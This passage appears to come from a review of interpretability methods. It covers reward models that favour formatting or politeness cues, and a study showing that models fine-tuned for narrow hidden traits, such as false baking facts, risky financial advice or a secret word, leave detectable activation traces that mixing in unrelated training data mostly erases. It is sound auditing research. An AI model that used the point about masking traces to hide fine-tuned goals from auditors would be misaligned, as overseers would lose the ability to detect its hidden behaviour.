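Deleting the features raised accuracy by 7.3 points on the hard part and barely changed it on the normal part. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points on the easy part, as one would expect after removing a cue that used to help. But the gap between the easy and hard parts only shrank from 42 points to about 30, so much of the preference for formatting remained.

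Sun and colleagues conclude that sparse features are necessary, because subtracting the average difference between the activations for Markdown and plain text ruined the models. But subtraction is a weak alternative, since it shifts the activations of every answer by the same amount, whether or not the answer contains Markdown. In two of the models, accuracy fell to about 20% on the easy part and rose to about 81% on the hard part, which suggests that these models now scored plain text higher. A fairer comparison would be to remove only the activations' component along the direction of that average difference, as Tigges and colleagues did for sentiment. A developer could also strip the Markdown from both answers before scoring them, as SHIFT's critics did with gendered words.

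Politeness is harder to remove with a simple program. When Sun and colleagues added polite phrases to the wrong answers, one reward model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, and deleting the relevant features raised it to 66.0%. In both experiments, the researchers knew the cue in advance and could write pairs that differed only in it. Nobody can yet write such pairs to separate "correct" from "looks correct to a human" in cases where people are mistaken.

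### Planted cues may be too easy to find

Researchers often plant a fault in a model to see whether a method can find it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that such models can be unusually easy to interpret. They examined 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as treating false claims about baking as true, giving risky financial advice or hiding a secret word.

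Researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into related words, and also added the averages to the model's activations while it wrote. With the averages added, a model trained on false baking facts wrote about baking in response to unrelated requests.

GPT-5 identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models, using these results and up to five prompts to each model and its original version. Without the activation differences, it succeeded for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

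Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If all the training texts concern baking, a model can reduce its error by representing baking all the time. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace. When the training data contained equal amounts of baking and unrelated text, GPT-5 no longer reliably identified the purpose of the training. But in some models, the mixing also weakened the false beliefs. Ordinary chatbot training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

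This makes success on planted faults weaker evidence about faults that arise by accident in broad training. The concern is smaller for the GPT-2 study of actors' names. The planted names were so rare that a trace of the fine-tuning would more likely point to film reviews in general than to a particular actor. The concern does not apply to SHIFT's biography classifier, because the researchers left the underlying language model unchanged.
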